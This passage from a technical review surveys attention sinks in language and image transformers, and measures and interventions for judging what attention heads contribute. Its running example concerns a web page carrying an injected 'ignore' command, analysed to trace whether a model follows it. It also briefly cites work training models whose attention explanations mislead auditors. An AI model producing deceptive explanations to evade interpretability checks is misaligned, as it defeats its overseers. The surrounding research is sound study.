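The test also involves no text generation. The researchers read the probability of each answer after one pass through the model, whereas hallucination, prompt injection and refusal usually unfold over many generated tokens. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues warn that generation is more sensitive to mistakes, because wrongly zeroing one head could spoil everything that follows. A head that a model does not need for MMLU might still help it copy a name from a document or detect that a request is harmful.

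The method picks new heads for every question, so the 12% figure does not imply that one could permanently delete 12% of a model's heads. Because the method zeroes many heads together, it also cannot distinguish heads that contribute nothing from heads whose contribution others can replace.

### Sinks with different functions

The short value vectors of sinks in language models suggest that many of these sinks are no-ops. But a model can still depend on attention to a no-op sink. In the toy model that Fesser and colleagues trained to leave some tokens unchanged, zeroing the sink's value vector had no effect. When they instead blocked attention to the sink and rescaled the remaining weights, the error rose from 0.019 to 0.144. Attention to the sink had kept the head's output small, and without it the head passed on vectors from other tokens.

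In the toy broadcast model, two layers attended heavily to the same token, with average weights of 92.9% and 96.7%. Fesser and colleagues replaced that token's value vector with the corresponding vector from another sequence. In the second layer, this transferred the other sequence's content to the output, reducing the error against that sequence's target from 1.91 to 0.23. In the first layer, it transferred almost nothing, and the error fell only to 1.87. Yet zeroing the vector in the first layer badly damaged performance on the original task. The model relied on the token in both layers, but only the second used its value vector to deliver the content directly, and the attention weights did not show this difference.

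They then examined DINOv2, a large pretrained vision transformer. Its no-op sinks, whose value vectors were less than a fifth of the usual length, were mostly in early and middle layers, and its broadcast sinks were mostly in deeper ones. Zeroing a no-op sink's value vector barely changed the final representations, while replacing it with an ordinary vector changed them considerably. Zeroing a broadcast sink's value vector did change them.

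Another swap experiment complicates the idea that broadcast sinks carry information. When Fesser and colleagues replaced a broadcast sink's value vector with one from a sink in another image, the representations changed much less than when they inserted an ordinary vector. The sink supplied roughly the same vector for every image, much as a broadcast sink at the first token of a language model would for every prompt.

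### Sinks in image generators

Diffusion models create an image by removing noise from it over many steps. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, tested whether the tokens that receive the most attention matter in Stable Diffusion 3. For each head in a middle layer, at each step, they blocked attention to the token that had received the most. Over 553 prompts, a score for how well the image matched the prompt changed by 0.0005, well within the 0.002 they had defined as negligible. Scores from a model trained to predict human preferences also stayed about the same.

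The images changed considerably. In a more aggressive test, Wu and Summa blocked the same token for every head in the layer. Blocking the top sink changed the image about six times as much as blocking a random token, with perceptual distances of 0.347 and 0.053. When they blocked 10 or 50 sinks, the predicted preference score fell more than when they blocked random tokens, but the images still matched the prompt. A researcher who looked only at the prompt score would conclude that these sinks are unnecessary, and could make the same mistake with a language model by looking only at MMLU.

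These sinks differ from the usual ones in language models. The strongest received about 9.5% of the attention on average in the middle layer, and they were almost never at the first position. Nearly all were text tokens, but Wu and Summa did not determine whether those tokens were padding or meaningful words. Some may therefore attract attention because of what they mean, unlike a true sink.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models*, found that the position of attention sinks depends on how the model generates images. Infinity-2B, which builds an image from coarse to fine and cannot look ahead, has a strong sink at its first token. The diffusion models FLUX.1 and Z-Image have sinks among the text tokens, at the boundary between text and image, and at image corners. Removing the heads with the strongest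 sinks changed the results more, on average, than removing random heads or heads with weak sinks. So in these models, a strong sink did not mean that a head was idle. But *Analysis of Attention in Video Diffusion Transformers* (2025) reports that skipping sink heads had little effect on the video generator Mochi.

### Collapsed heads in BLOOM

Schallon (2026), in *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, treats sink heads as damaged and tries to repair them in BLOOM, a family of open multilingual language models. Schallon counts a head as collapsed if it gives more than half of its attention to the first token, or if its attention has very low entropy. In four BLOOM models, 31% to 44% of heads collapsed onto the first token.

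Schallon gave the collapsed heads of a 1.7-billion-parameter model new random query, key and value matrices, and set their output projections to zero so that they would not disrupt the model at first. Schallon then trained only these heads. After two rounds, 379 of the 384 heads counted as healthy, up from 242. Training the collapsed heads without randomizing their matrices restored none of them.

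The repaired model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 16.99 to 15.10 on its training text but rose from 21.45 to 28.76 on 12 other passages. Schallon attributes this increase to the narrow training text. A second version, trained on ordinary web pages, improved from 32.42 to 29.30 on unseen pages from the same collection, but it also became worse on the 12 passages. Its improvement could come from the extra training on web pages rather than from the repair.

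In another of Schallon's experiments, adding 18 more heads to the procedure, 14 of them healthy, lowered the best training perplexity to 12.70. If randomizing and retraining mostly healthy heads helps at least as much, the gain probably comes more from fitting the training text than from curing a defect.

The proposed cause also conflicts with the study's own figures. BLOOM uses ALiBi, which lowers an attention score in proportion to the distance between two tokens, with a different slope for each head. Schallon argues that the steepest slopes force heads to collapse, but the collapsed heads are mainly those with high index numbers, which have the gentlest slopes in the slope table. At a distance of 100 tokens, the penalty is 70.71 for the first head in a layer and only 0.39 for the last. A simpler explanation is that only heads with gentle slopes can attend to a distant first token and use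 it as a sink.

Schallon's diagnosis relies on attention weights throughout. The study assumes that the first token's value vector contributes little, and it does not measure the output of the collapsed heads. A head therefore counts as "healthy" if it attends to other tokens, whether or not it adds anything useful.

### Idle, useful or pathological

There is good evidence that many sink heads in language models are idle. The first token's value vector is usually short, and Fu and colleagues report that setting it to zero barely reduced performance in the models they tested. In the MMLU experiments, a head's output was a better guide to idleness than its attention to the first token. These findings concern what a head adds on a given input and don't establish whether the model benefits from the head's ability to be idle.

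Ran-Milo's proof, the over-mixing account and the toy model in which blocking the sink caused errors all support the view that sinks are good because they let a head do nothing when its usual function would do harm. The evidence is strongest in small models with tasks designed to require this. In large language models, Xiao and colleagues saw a breakdown after they removed the first tokens. This also supports the view, but less directly, because the models had learned to rely on a sink and lost it without retraining.

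Calling sinks pathological requires evidence that a model does better without them, which Schallon's results do not provide. Fu and colleagues come closer. They trained models with 0.6, 1 and 2 billion parameters, with and without a penalty that pushes each layer to use its heads more evenly. The penalty raised the average benchmark score in all nine comparisons, by 0.15 to 1.40 points, which suggests that idle heads waste some capacity.

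The sinks may not have caused the waste, because some of those models had gates that could silence a head without a sink, and they still developed the same imbalance between heads. For ordinary models, Fu and colleagues also define a head's activity as one minus its weight on the first token, which leaves out vector length. This measure could misidentify which heads are idle in models like OLMo-2, where the first-token rule missed most of the removable heads.

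A strong sink during a failed answer therefore has several possible explanations. There may have been nothing relevant for the head to add, or the head may have output almost nothing when it should have passed on an instruction. It may also have supplied a constant vector that the model needs for every input. Comparing the head's output in failed and successful answers can narrow these down, and intervening on the head can test whether its low output contributed to the failure.

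### Gates and learned sink logits

Gates and learned sink logits, which some newer models use, let a head be quiet without a sink. The gate in Qwen3-Next follows a design that Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*. In the form that Fu and colleagues describe, the head computes the gate from the token it is updating:

gᵢ = σ(xᵢ · w), head output = gᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼuⱼ.

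Here w is a learned vector, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

A learned sink logit instead adds a score z to the softmax denominator:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ) + exp(z)).

If the exponentials of the real tokens' scores add up to 1 and exp(z) is 9, those tokens share only 10% of the attention and the other 90% goes to no token. Fu and colleagues show that this has the same effect as a gate, and that an ordinary sink with a zero value vector does too.

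In the earlier web-page example, suppose the opening marker's value vector is exactly zero and three heads pass on the same mixture of "summarize", "ignore" and "the". The heads in the second and third rows give the marker no weight.

| Design | Weight on the marker | Weight on "summarize" | Gate | Weight × gate for "summarize" | Entropy of the recorded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 0.90 | 0.06 | none | 0.06 | 0.41 |
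| Learned sink logit | 0 | 0.06 | none | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Gated attention | 0 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.90 |

With the same value vectors, all three heads add the same vector to the residual stream. Yet their raw weights would suggest that the gated model gives the instruction ten times as much attention as the other two. Under the first-token rule, the ordinary head would count as idle and the other two as active. Rescaling the second head's weights to sum to 1 would make it look like the gated head and hide that 90% of its attention went to no token.

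Multiplying each weight by the gate makes the comparison fair in this example because the value vectors are identical. Value vectors differ between real models, so the calculation must include them too. The problem affects widely used models. According to Fu and colleagues, Llama 3 and Qwen3 use ordinary softmax, while Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 use gates, as Qwen3-Next does. A detection threshold set on Qwen3's raw weights could therefore fail on Qwen3.5 even if both models used an instruction in the same way.

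Gates may also change which kind of sink remains. Fesser and colleagues trained vision transformers with and without gates, and used value vectors and outputs to count each kind of sink. Gating reduced no-op sinks from 0.25 per image to zero, but broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. When the gated models also had a separate route for information shared by all positions, broadcast sinks fell to 0.53. Without gates, the same route reduced them to 0.04, but accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, fell from 60.2% to 54.9%. If gated language models show a similar shift, a large weight on a sink in Qwen3.5 would be more likely to come with a substantial value vector than the same weight in Llama 3.

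## Measures that include the value vectors

Raw attention weights leave out the value vectors, so researchers have built measures that include them. The simplest multiplies each weight by the length of its value vector. Others also account for the vector's direction, the rest of the layer, or the path through several layers. These measures correct much of the distortion caused by attention sinks, but different measures often rank different tokens as most important.

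### Weight multiplied by length

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed replacing the raw attention weight with the weighted value norm, aᵢⱼ‖uⱼ‖. They tested it on BERT-base, which has 144 heads, using 992 Wikipedia sequences, each containing two consecutive paragraphs. For each kind of token, they calculated the rank correlation between the attention weight and the vector's length, ‖uⱼ‖, where −1 would mean that larger weights always went with shorter vectors.

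| Kind of token | Rank correlation between weight and length |
|---|---|
| Separator between passages | −0.69 |
| Marker that opens the text | −0.34 |
| Commas and periods | −0.25 |
| All other tokens | −0.06 |

Raw weights had suggested that BERT draws heavily on separators, opening markers and punctuation. The weighted norms reversed this conclusion, because BERT's heads tended to give these tokens large weights when the tokens' vectors were short. This supported Clark and colleagues' suggestion that a head attends to the separator when it has no information to add.

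Common words also had shorter vectors. A word's frequency rank, which is 1 for the most common word, had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector but only 0.06 with its attention weight. BERT therefore seems to reduce the influence of common words by shortening their vectors, which a heatmap of attention weights does not show.

Kobayashi and colleagues then used both measures to match words in a German-to-English translation model. For each English word, they chose the German word with the highest score and compared these pairs with alignments made by people. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with raw weights and 25.0% with weighted norms. Two standard alignment programs, fast_align and GIZA++, had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%.

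These figures come from matching each German word to the English word the model had just received. When each German word was matched instead to the English word the model was about to produce, norms still outperformed weights in the best layer, with an error rate of 41.4% against 47.7% for weights. But the layer with the largest norms had an error rate of 83.0%, so a large norm did not reliably indicate a good alignment. The test also measures agreement with human judgement, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

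Researchers still use vector lengths. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) scores heads by the average length of their outputs, and *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses value norms to interpret its hallucination probe. But length alone cannot reveal cancellation, which Fesser and colleagues note can also leave a head with almost no output.

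### Adding direction

Cunningham and Muça Cirone include direction by measuring how far each token's vector extends along the head output. If oᵢ is the head output at token i, the contribution weight of token j is

cᵢⱼ = (aᵢⱼuⱼ · oᵢ) / ‖oᵢ‖².

The contribution weights of all tokens sum to 1, because the weighted vectors add up to oᵢ, and oᵢ · oᵢ equals ‖oᵢ‖². Unlike an attention weight, a contribution weight can be negative, which means that the token's weighted vector has a component opposite to oᵢ. It can also exceed 1 if other tokens cancel part of what the token adds.

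The formula splits into three factors:

cᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ × (‖uⱼ‖ / ‖oᵢ‖) × cos(uⱼ, oᵢ).

These are the attention weight, the length of the vector relative to the output, and the cosine of the angle between the vector and the output. The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

In the earlier web-page example, suppose the vector for "summarize" points east, the vectors for "ignore" and the opening marker point west, and the vector for "the" points north. The head output is then 0.30 − 0.12 − 0.09 = 0.09 east and 0.04 north. Its squared length is 0.09² + 0.04² = 0.0097, so the contribution weight of "summarize" is 0.30 × 0.09 / 0.0097, or about 2.8.

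| Token | Attention weight | Weighted value norm | Direction | Contribution weight | Contribution weight if the marker's vector were twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 0.90 | 0.09 | West | −0.8 | 0 |
| "summarize" | 0.06 | 0.30 | East | 2.8 | 0 |
| "ignore" | 0.03 | 0.12 | West | −1.1 | 0 |
| "the" | 0.01 | 0.04 | North | 0.2 | 1 |

The contribution weights sum to exactly 1 before rounding. The weighted norms add up to 0.55, but the output's length is only 0.098. The marker and "ignore" together cancel 70% of what "summarize" adds, and neither the weights nor the norms show this cancellation.

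The last column shows that the measure becomes unstable when the output is small. If the marker's vector had length 0.2 instead of 0.1, the east and west parts would cancel exactly, leaving only the 0.04 to the north, and "the" would receive all the credit. If the marker's vector had length 0.25, the output would point partly west and the contribution weight of "summarize" would be −3.7. The vector from "summarize" is the same in all three cases, so researchers should report the length of the output alongside the contribution weights.

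Removing a token can change the head's output even when the token's contribution weight is zero. When the marker's vector has length 0.2, "summarize" has a contribution weight of zero, but removing it would change the output from 0.04 north to mostly 0.30 west. The measure divides up the output the head actually produced and does not predict what the head would produce without a token.

To compare tokens across heads, Cunningham and Muça Cirone replace oᵢ with the combined output of all heads in the layer, which usually gives steadier results. If the other heads together add a vector of length 1 pointing east, "summarize" contributes 0.27 of the combined output and "ignore" contributes −0.11. However, each token's score then depends on the other heads. If that vector points north instead, "the" contributes 0.04 and "summarize" only 0.02.

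### Removing tokens to compare the measures

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested whether these measures identify the tokens that a model relies on. They averaged each token's score over later positions, ignoring the sign of contribution weights, and ranked the tokens in each layer. They then set the value vectors of the highest-ranked tokens to zero and recorded the rise in perplexity. A large rise meant that the measure had identified important tokens. In a second test they removed the lowest-ranked tokens, which should do little harm if the measure is good.

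The experiments used Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, with up to 512 tokens of text from mathematics problems or educational web pages. On the mathematics problems, contribution weights performed best in every model and at every removal rate. Raw weights performed worst, weighted norms did better, and adding direction brought the largest improvement. The order was similar on the web pages, although DeepSeek-7B's results partly differed when the highest-ranked tokens were removed.

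They also removed low-ranked tokens from Llama-3.1-8B while it answered questions from MMLU and other benchmarks. They could remove more tokens before accuracy fell when they ranked them by contribution weights.

The main tests exclude sinks, which the researchers identified as tokens whose cosine similarity with the first token is above 0.95. Excluding them is reasonable when testing which words carry meaning, but it leaves out the tokens on which raw weights and contribution weights differ most.

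In an appendix test, the procedure could also remove sinks. Removing the tokens with the largest attention weights made the models collapse immediately, while removing those with the largest contribution weights degraded them more gradually. Cunningham and Muça Cirone conclude that raw weights overstate the importance of sinks. But the main tests counted a larger rise in perplexity as evidence of a better ranking, and by that standard the raw weights gave the better ranking here, because removing their top-ranked tokens did the most damage.

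In the test that removed the lowest-ranked tokens, most of the measures ranked some of Qwen3-8B's sinks as unimportant, and removing those sinks made the model deteriorate early. Contribution weights are therefore a better guide than raw weights to which ordinary words matter, but a low contribution weight doesn't show that a model can do without a sink.

### What determines a token's contribution

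Cunningham and Muça Cirone next fitted each of the three factors, and each product of two factors, to the contribution weights of Llama-3.1-8B in 32 samples of educational web text. The table gives the share of the variance that each fit explains.

| Factors multiplied together | All tokens | First token only | All tokens except the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.055 | 0.079 | 0.449 |
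| Relative length | 0.000 | 0.027 | 0.000 |
| Cosine | 0.036 | 0.518 | 0.028 |
| Weight and length | 0.489 | 0.157 | 0.579 |
| Weight and cosine | 0.305 | 0.611 | 0.834 |
| Length and cosine | 0.020 | 0.725 | 0.021 |

Over all tokens, the attention weight explains only 5.5% of the variance. Leaving out the first token raises this to 44.9%, so the sink accounts for much of the mismatch. Among the remaining tokens, weight and direction together explain 83.4%. The mathematics problems gave similar results.

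The paper concludes that direction matters more than length at all positions, but the table supports this only for tokens after the first. Over all tokens, weight and length explain more than weight and direction, probably because length separates the sink from everything else. A researcher who mainly wants to correct for sinks can mostly rely on the weighted norm, while direction helps more when comparing ordinary words.

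The regressions show how closely simpler measures approximate contribution weights. They are not evidence that contribution weights are right, because a contribution weight is by definition the product of the three factors.

In the same study, sinks distorted entropy substantially: the average attention entropy in Llama-3.1-8B was 1.21 with the first token and 2.61 without it. With weighted norms in place of raw weights, the figures were 2.30 and 2.58, so including length removed most of the difference.

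### Sinks that oppose other tokens

In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token received 70.8% of the attention on average but contributed only 14.2% of the attention layers' output. Its share of the weighted norms was similar, at 15.9%. Direction does not always reduce the first token's share further. In the 1B model the share was 24.3% by contribution weight and 14.7% by weighted norm. (The paper gives identical figures for the 3B and 8B models, so one set may be a copying error.)

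The sink's value vector is short, but it tends to cancel part of what the other tokens' vectors have in common. Across layers, the first token's value vector had an average cosine of about −0.2 with those of later tokens, and the later tokens' vectors had a cosine of about 0.2 with one another. In the four-token example, zeroing the marker's vector would almost double the length of the output, from 0.098 to 0.184.

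Cunningham and Muça Cirone gradually shrank the value vector of the first token, the attention sink, in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B and measured perplexity on 128 web texts of 1,024 tokens. Perplexity rose steadily as the vector became shorter, which suggests that the sink's vector is not inert.

Because of this opposition, a head is not necessarily quietest when the sink has all the weight. Let s be the sink's weight, ‖u₁‖ the length of its vector, and κ the length that the other tokens' weighted sum would have if they had all the weight. Let γ be the dot product of that sum with the sink's vector. Then, approximately,

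‖head output‖² ≈ s²‖u₁‖² + 2s(1 − s)γ + (1 − s)²κ².

If ‖u₁‖ is 0.4, κ is 2 and γ is −0.3, the output reaches its minimum length of 0.34 when the sink's weight is about 0.90. At a weight of 1, the length is 0.40. In such a head, a rise in the sink's weight from 0.90 to 0.99 would not mean that the output had become shorter.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone suggest that the sink keeps many small attention weights from adding up to a meaningless push in the direction that the other vectors share. In heads with short outputs, the outputs lay outside the typical range of directions of ordinary value vectors, but they moved into that range when the researchers zeroed the sink's vector. This fits their account but does not show that this push raised the perplexity.

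Fu and colleagues zeroed the first token's value vector in two Qwen3 models and described the loss as negligible, though their detailed results are less uniform. Their table compares zeroing the vector in all heads with zeroing it only in heads that gave the first token more than 75% of their attention on average.

| Model and benchmark | No change | Zeroed in all heads | Zeroed only in strong sink heads |
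|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, average of nine benchmarks | 70.36 | 64.10 | 70.38 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU only | 75.42 | 50.27 | 75.46 |
| Qwen3-14B, average of nine benchmarks | 66.91 | 65.90 | 67.09 |

A 25-point fall on MMLU is substantial. But zeroing the first token's value vector only in the strong sink heads did almost no harm, so most of the damage in the 8B model must come from heads that attend to that token less. Those heads could also explain why perplexity rose in Llama-3.1-8B when Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank the vector in every head of the affected layers.

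### Residual connections, normalization and several layers

A layer adds the head outputs to the token's existing representation, which the residual connection carries forward. It also rescales vectors, a step called layer normalization. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extended norms to both steps. They split the result into a part from other tokens and a part from the token itself, then calculated

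mixing ratio = ‖part from other tokens‖ / (‖part from other tokens‖ + ‖part from the token itself‖).

In BERT-base, the average ratio was 97.1% by attention weights and 85.2% by weighted norms. It fell to 22.3% when the measure also included the residual connection, and to 18.8% when it included layer normalization as well. Attention in a single layer therefore changes a token's representation much less than a heatmap suggests. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) objects that the residual connection already carries context from earlier layers. A low ratio means that one layer adds little new context, but the representation may still contain a lot from earlier layers.

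Attention rollout instead traces attention back through all layers to the original words. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average the heads in each layer to get a matrix A of attention weights. They then give half of the total to the residual connection:

Â = 0.5A + 0.5I,

where I is the identity matrix, which links each token only to itself. Multiplying the matrices of successive layers adds up all the paths from an input word to a later representation. Abnar and Zuidema tested this on a six-layer model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They measured each word's importance by replacing it with an "unknown" token and recording the loss of confidence in the right answer. At the last layer, the rank correlation with these scores was 0.71 for rollout and 0.29 for raw weights.

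Rollout still leaves out the value vectors, and it gives attention and the residual connection equal weight. Abnar and Zuidema also warn that it favours early tokens in models where tokens cannot attend to later ones. Attention sinks make this bias extreme. If every later token gives the first token 90% of its attention in each of ten layers, rollout assigns about 99.75% (1 − 0.55¹⁰) of the last token's score to the first token.

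Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, combine rollout's multiplication of layers with a measure that uses the value vectors. Their method, ALTI, includes the residual connection and layer normalization. They avoid norms because norms ignore direction and because a few unusually large entries can dominate them. ALTI instead gives a token a higher score when its transformed vector tⱼ is closer to the attention block's output yᵢ:

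score = max(0, ‖yᵢ‖₁ − ‖yᵢ − tⱼ‖₁).

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. ALTI rescales the scores in each layer to sum to 1 before it multiplies the layers together.

Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI by deleting its highest-ranked words from film reviews. BERT's confidence in its original prediction fell by an average of 0.317, compared with 0.074 when they deleted rollout's highest-ranked words. In a version of ALTI that used Euclidean lengths, replacing distances with norms reduced the drop from 0.300 to 0.134.

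Distance doesn't distinguish a vector that opposes the output from one that overshoots it. In the four-token example, applying the formula to the head output would assign the entire score to "the" and none to "Summarize", because the vector for "Summarize" is much longer than the output that remains after cancellation. ALTI normally covers the whole attention block, where the residual connection makes such a case less likely.

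*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* introduces value zeroing, which measures a token's effect on a layer by setting the token's value vectors to zero in every head, while keeping the attention weights and the residual connection unchanged. The token's score is how much the layer's output changes, including the effect of the feed-forward network. Each test sentence had one word that determined the right answer, such as "pictures" in "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", where the model had to fill in "do". Raw attention weights were worse than random scores at picking out these words.

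The study also combined each measure across layers and compared the results with the effect of blanking out each word. These are the rank correlations for BERT before and after extra training on the task.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Weighted value norms | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Norms with residual connection and normalization | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| ALTI | 0.17 | 0.19 |
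| Value zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Norms did worse once they covered the residual connection and normalization, so including more of the layer did not always help. The correlation for attention weights here also comes from rollout, which had reached 0.71 in Abnar and Zuidema's small model on a similar grammatical task. A measure that works in one model may therefore fail in another. Even value zeroing had a correlation of only 0.31. The study tested only models that read in both directions, so its ranking of the methods may not hold for current language models.

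### From a head's output to the model's answer

The norm of the vector a head adds does not show whether later layers use it, since the vector's length may not match its effect on them. Direct logit attribution partly addresses this by measuring how much a component directly raises the model's score for a particular next word. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) applies it to each source token separately, which could show, for example, how much a head's vector from "summarize" raises the score of the first word of a summary.

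The paper warns that this may mislead in longer texts, because models move information between tokens and may store it at intermediate positions. The same problem affects weighted norms and contribution weights. A vector that a head takes from a comma may carry information from an instruction many words earlier, so a large contribution from the comma would not mean the comma itself mattered.

Later layers can also erase what a head has added. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) found heads in a four-layer transformer that consistently remove the output of earlier heads. An early head's output could therefore have a large norm, and even a large direct effect on the score for a word, without affecting the final answer.

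A token can also affect a head's output without contributing any vector, like the no-op sink that kept a head's output small in the toy model by Fesser and colleagues. If the opening marker's value vector were exactly zero, its weighted norm and contribution weight would both be zero, and value zeroing would detect no effect. But blocking attention to the marker and rescaling the remaining weights would make the head's output ten times as long. The measures don't detect this effect because they leave the attention weights unchanged.

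A contribution that reaches the final layer may still not change the answer. One head may take a large vector from an injected command, but another head may supply the same information, or the model may detect the command and refuse to follow it. To find out whether the first head caused the model to follow the command, researchers have to change that head's output and compare the answers.

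## Experiments that intervene on attention, and their limits

By 2019, when many text classifiers were still recurrent networks, researchers were changing attention weights to test explanations. Their results started a dispute over whether attention explains a prediction. Newer methods change a transformer attention head's weights, its output, or what a later component receives from it. Such experiments can support causal claims that measurements alone cannot, but their results depend on what researchers change, what they replace it with and what they measure afterwards.

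### The dispute over attention as explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. They mainly tested bidirectional LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and produce one vector per word. A single attention layer averages these vectors, and a small classifier makes the prediction from the average.

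Jain and Wallace found that attention weights agreed only weakly with gradients, which measure how much the prediction responds to a small change in each word. The mean rank correlation was 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts. They then shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. In many texts the change was small, even when one word had originally received a large weight.

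Jain and Wallace searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the model's prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", yet the model gave the review the same score. They concluded that a heatmap highlighting "waste" does not show that the word was responsible for the score.

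In one exception, shuffling the weights considerably changed the model's positive diagnoses of diabetes from hospital notes, probably because a few words were enough to indicate the disease. In another, the correlation between attention weights and gradients on film reviews rose to about 0.65 when a simpler model processed each word separately. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent network causes the mismatch, because its vector for one word can contain information from all the others. If most of the vectors already carry the sentiment of the whole review, almost any average of them will carry it too.

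In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) removed items from the attention layer instead of rearranging the weights. In classifiers with five or ten possible answers, they set chosen weights to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to 1. Removing the item with the largest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random item, but in 84% to 90% of documents, neither removal changed the model's decision.

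Serrano and Smith next removed items from the top of a ranking until the decision changed. With a good ranking, this should take few removals. Ranking by gradients took fewer removals than ranking by attention weights for over half the documents in 10 of the 16 models that mixed context into each word's vector. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention weights are a noisy guide to importance, a milder conclusion than Jain and Wallace's.

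In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the weak correlations but disputed the experiments with alternative weights. A trained part of the model computes the original weights. Jain and Wallace instead constructed alternatives separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Even if such a model exists, the original model may still have used its own weights, because several explanations can fit one prediction.

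Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the models needed attention by training versions that gave every word the same weight. On news articles, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.960 with equal weights and 0.964 with learned ones. Because this task doesn't require particular weights, shuffling the learned weights is weak evidence about whether attention explains a model's predictions. On the diabetes notes, equal weights reduced the score from 0.775 to 0.706.

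Wiegreffe and Pinter also transferred the weights to a simpler network that processes each word without its context. If the weights identify important words, they should help this network too. The table gives the simpler network's F1 scores with four sets of weights. The adversarial weights come from a model they trained to make similar predictions with different attention.

| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
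|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's attention weights helped in every task, so they were not arbitrary. The adversarial weights were much less useful than the LSTM's in three tasks but just as useful in the fourth, on anemia. Whether a model has equally good alternatives to its attention weights therefore depends on the task.

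*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) describes a way to train models whose attention weights can mislead an auditor about what the models rely on. Because the models produce these weights themselves, the method avoids the objection that no model would produce the alternative weights. A heatmap from such a model would display the weights accurately and still give the wrong explanation.

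The figures from these studies do not apply to large language models. In the 2019 classifiers, one attention layer fed the classifier directly. A large transformer has hundreds of heads, and changing one alters the residual stream from which later heads compute their weights. The studies' arguments are still relevant, however. Finding alternative weights that leave the answer unchanged doesn't prove that the model ignored the original weights. A token's vector also contains information from other tokens, so attention to a token is not the same as attention to the word at that position.

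Later work has not ended the dispute. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides relied mainly on experiments and that no theory had settled the question. In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) reject earlier formal arguments that attention weights in transformers are irrelevant to explanation, and propose isolating the part of the weights that affects the output. This makes sense because some changes to the weights have no effect. For example, if two tokens have identical value vectors, moving weight from one to the other leaves the head's output the same.

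### Four ways to intervene in a transformer

Researchers now use several methods to test heads inside a transformer. Each answers a different question.

| Method | What researchers change | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Head ablation | They replace a head's output with zero, an average, or its output on another prompt | Does the model need what this head adds here? |
| Attention knockout | They block attention from some tokens to others, usually by setting the scores to minus infinity before the softmax | Does the answer depend on this direct route between tokens? |
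| Activation patching | They copy an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another | Does the difference in behaviour follow this activation? |
| Path patching | They copy an activation only into the input of chosen later components | Through which later components does this head affect the answer? |

An assistant might summarize one web page correctly but obey an injected command on another. With attention knockout, researchers could stop the last token of the prompt from attending to the command. If the assistant still obeys, information from the command may have reached the last token through a comma or another token in between.

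For activation patching, researchers would run the model on both pages, save a head's output from one run and insert it into the other. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) distinguish two directions in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. In noising, researchers insert an activation from the altered prompt into a run on the original to see whether the behaviour breaks. In denoising, they insert an activation from the original prompt into a run on the altered one to see whether the behaviour returns.

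If patching a head in layer 10 changes the answer, the head might have affected the final prediction directly, or it might have changed where a head in layer 20 attends. Path patching separates these possibilities. Researchers compute the input the layer-20 head would have received with the patched output, give it only to that head, and leave the original input in place everywhere else.

### Where a head attends and what it writes

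Changing a head's attention weights and removing its output can lead to opposite conclusions about the head's importance. In the four-token web-page example, the opening marker has 90% of the weight, and the head's output has a length of only 0.098. Zeroing the head removes this short vector, which suggests that the head hardly matters. Blocking attention to the marker raises the weights on "summarize", "ignore" and "the" to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the head adds 1.8 east and 0.4 north, a vector about nineteen times as long. If this ruins the answer, the head seems very important.

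Both results would be correct. The model works without the head's output, but it depends on that output staying close to zero, as in the toy model by Fesser and colleagues.

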